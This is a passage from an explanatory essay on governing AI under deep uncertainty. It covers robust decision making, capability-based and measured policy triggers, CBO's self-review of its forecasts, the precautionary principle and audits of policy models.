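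The analyst would then vary the other numbers. If hiring takes six months, the trigger costs at most £56 million extra, whatever the monthly harm. If it takes nine months, the full team arrives a month late even in the steady model, and the trigger becomes the riskier choice when monthly harm is severe. So the government should find out how fast it can hire, which is much easier than working out which growth curve is right. It could also start hiring at 80 hours, but it would pay for an unnecessary full team if growth levelled off at 100.

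The method's results still depend on which futures the analyst includes. Adding ten versions of the levelling-off model would make the trigger look better without any new evidence, because the number of futures in which a policy succeeds isn't a probability. All three models also use time horizons, so if these overstate what AI can do in real work, all three share the error.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making for AI. It argues that without this method, deep uncertainty leads either to gridlock, because people can't agree on assumptions, or to overconfident plans that fail when events differ from the forecast.

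### Triggers that need no model

The trigger in the example uses a measured quantity, the time horizon, but it took a model to connect 160 hours to the need for a team. Other triggers need less modelling. A school authority could test pupils without AI each year and require more unaided practice if scores fell by a set amount. The authority would not need the skill-loss model's critical AI capability of 0.85, an index to measure capability, or a theory of why scores fell.

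The authority still has to allow for noise. If each year's average has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two years has a standard error of 4.2. When nothing had changed, a trigger set at a 5-point fall would still go off about 12 percent of the time. A 10-point trigger would do so less than 1 percent of the time, but it would detect real losses later.

A measured trigger therefore works best when harm builds slowly and can be undone. When harm is fast or permanent, a government needs an earlier signal, and only some kind of model can connect that signal to the harm. Sarma and colleagues similarly would tie security measures to what AI systems can do, and changes in workforce policy to observed job losses and productivity. They also want several imperfect indicators, updated often, because annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances as quickly as some forecasters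 expect.

### A forecaster that grades itself

A model's past accuracy is the most direct evidence of how much weight it deserves. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes reviews of its own accuracy. In its April 2026 transparency report, CBO describes the previous year's reviews of its deficit and debt projections and a comparison of its past economic forecasts with those of other organisations. CBO also explains why its current projections differ from earlier ones, and publishes some of its code so that outsiders can try other assumptions.

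Comparing forecasters helps to separate bad luck from bad method. If every forecaster missed a recession, CBO's error is little evidence against its model in particular. A fair review must also allow for tax and spending laws that Congress passed after the forecast, much as Hausfather and colleagues corrected old climate projections for unforeseen emissions.

Long forecasts are harder to grade. CBO's published range for average GDP growth covers twelve years, and only four separate periods of that length have passed since the office was created in the mid-1970s. The reviews also grade whole forecasts, so they can't show whether one small component, such as the tenth of a point for AI, was right.

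Sarma and colleagues want similar checks for influential AI models, including systematic comparison of their predictions with outcomes. They also argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. CBO evaluates its own work, so outside scrutiny matters for it too, though it at least has a long record to examine.

### Acting before anyone has tested the model

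Some decisions can't wait for a long record, because by then it may be too late to prevent the damage. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which more than 170 governments adopted, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The argument is strongest when the precaution is reversible. If a year's caution costs 10 and would prevent a permanent loss of 200, the caution is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss is above 5 percent.

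Opponents of precaution can use the same calculation. An untested model can't be used to tell a 2 percent chance from a 10 percent chance, and the decision depends on that difference. Caution also causes losses, which may be permanent too if a research team breaks up or a company moves abroad. Sytsma put the cost of giving up AI agents at more than a year's GDP. If every alarming model justified a halt, there would be no limit to the precautions a government had to take.

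Much depends on whether the harm is irreversible, and that claim often comes from the untested model itself. Park and colleagues' warning that lost skills would take centuries to recover did not even follow from their own equations. By contrast, physical evidence independent of economic damage functions shows that carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time. Officials should ask for evidence of irreversibility from outside the model before giving it much weight.

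Governments can avoid much of this dispute by taking cheap, reversible steps. Sarma and colleagues argue that plans for the harder scenarios often produce tools that also help in milder ones. Both rulebooks also allow early use of a model. British analysts may skip some steps when the need for urgent analysis outweighs the risk of poor quality, and American banks may use an unvalidated model under tighter limits. A government could likewise let a new AI model justify more measurement and a small testing team, but not yet a ban.

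### Whether the rules improve decisions

There is little direct evidence that any of these practices leads to better decisions. *The AQuA Book* credits its first edition with a significant contribution to cultural change in government, but gives no count of errors before and after. It also describes a mistake in the Department for Education's school funding allocations for 2024–25. An independent review praised the department's openness about the mistake, but the department's quality checks had not caught it.

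Audits can change how much weight people give a model. Saltelli and colleagues describe an audit that listed about 30 calculation steps and assumptions behind an estimate of the cost of a nuclear accident. After seeing the list, stakeholders largely rejected the model as a tool for policy. It is unknown whether they then made a better decision.

Robust decision making is even harder to judge by results, because only one future happens. If growth turned out steady in the example above, the trigger would have cost £48 million more than the fixed date but could still have been the right choice.

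Comparing forecasts with outcomes is the practice with the best evidence behind it. Weather forecasters have improved their models by testing millions of forecasts, and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub allowed a similar test of epidemic models. But better forecasts don't guarantee better decisions. Sarma and colleagues find that officials have often underused forecasts, partly because the forecasts didn't show how a decision would change the outcome. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment policy.

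Governments could test their rules at little cost. HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, already has a small team that reviews a sample of its business-critical models. If the team chose that sample at random, the department could measure how much the reviews help by comparing the number of errors later found in reviewed and unreviewed models.
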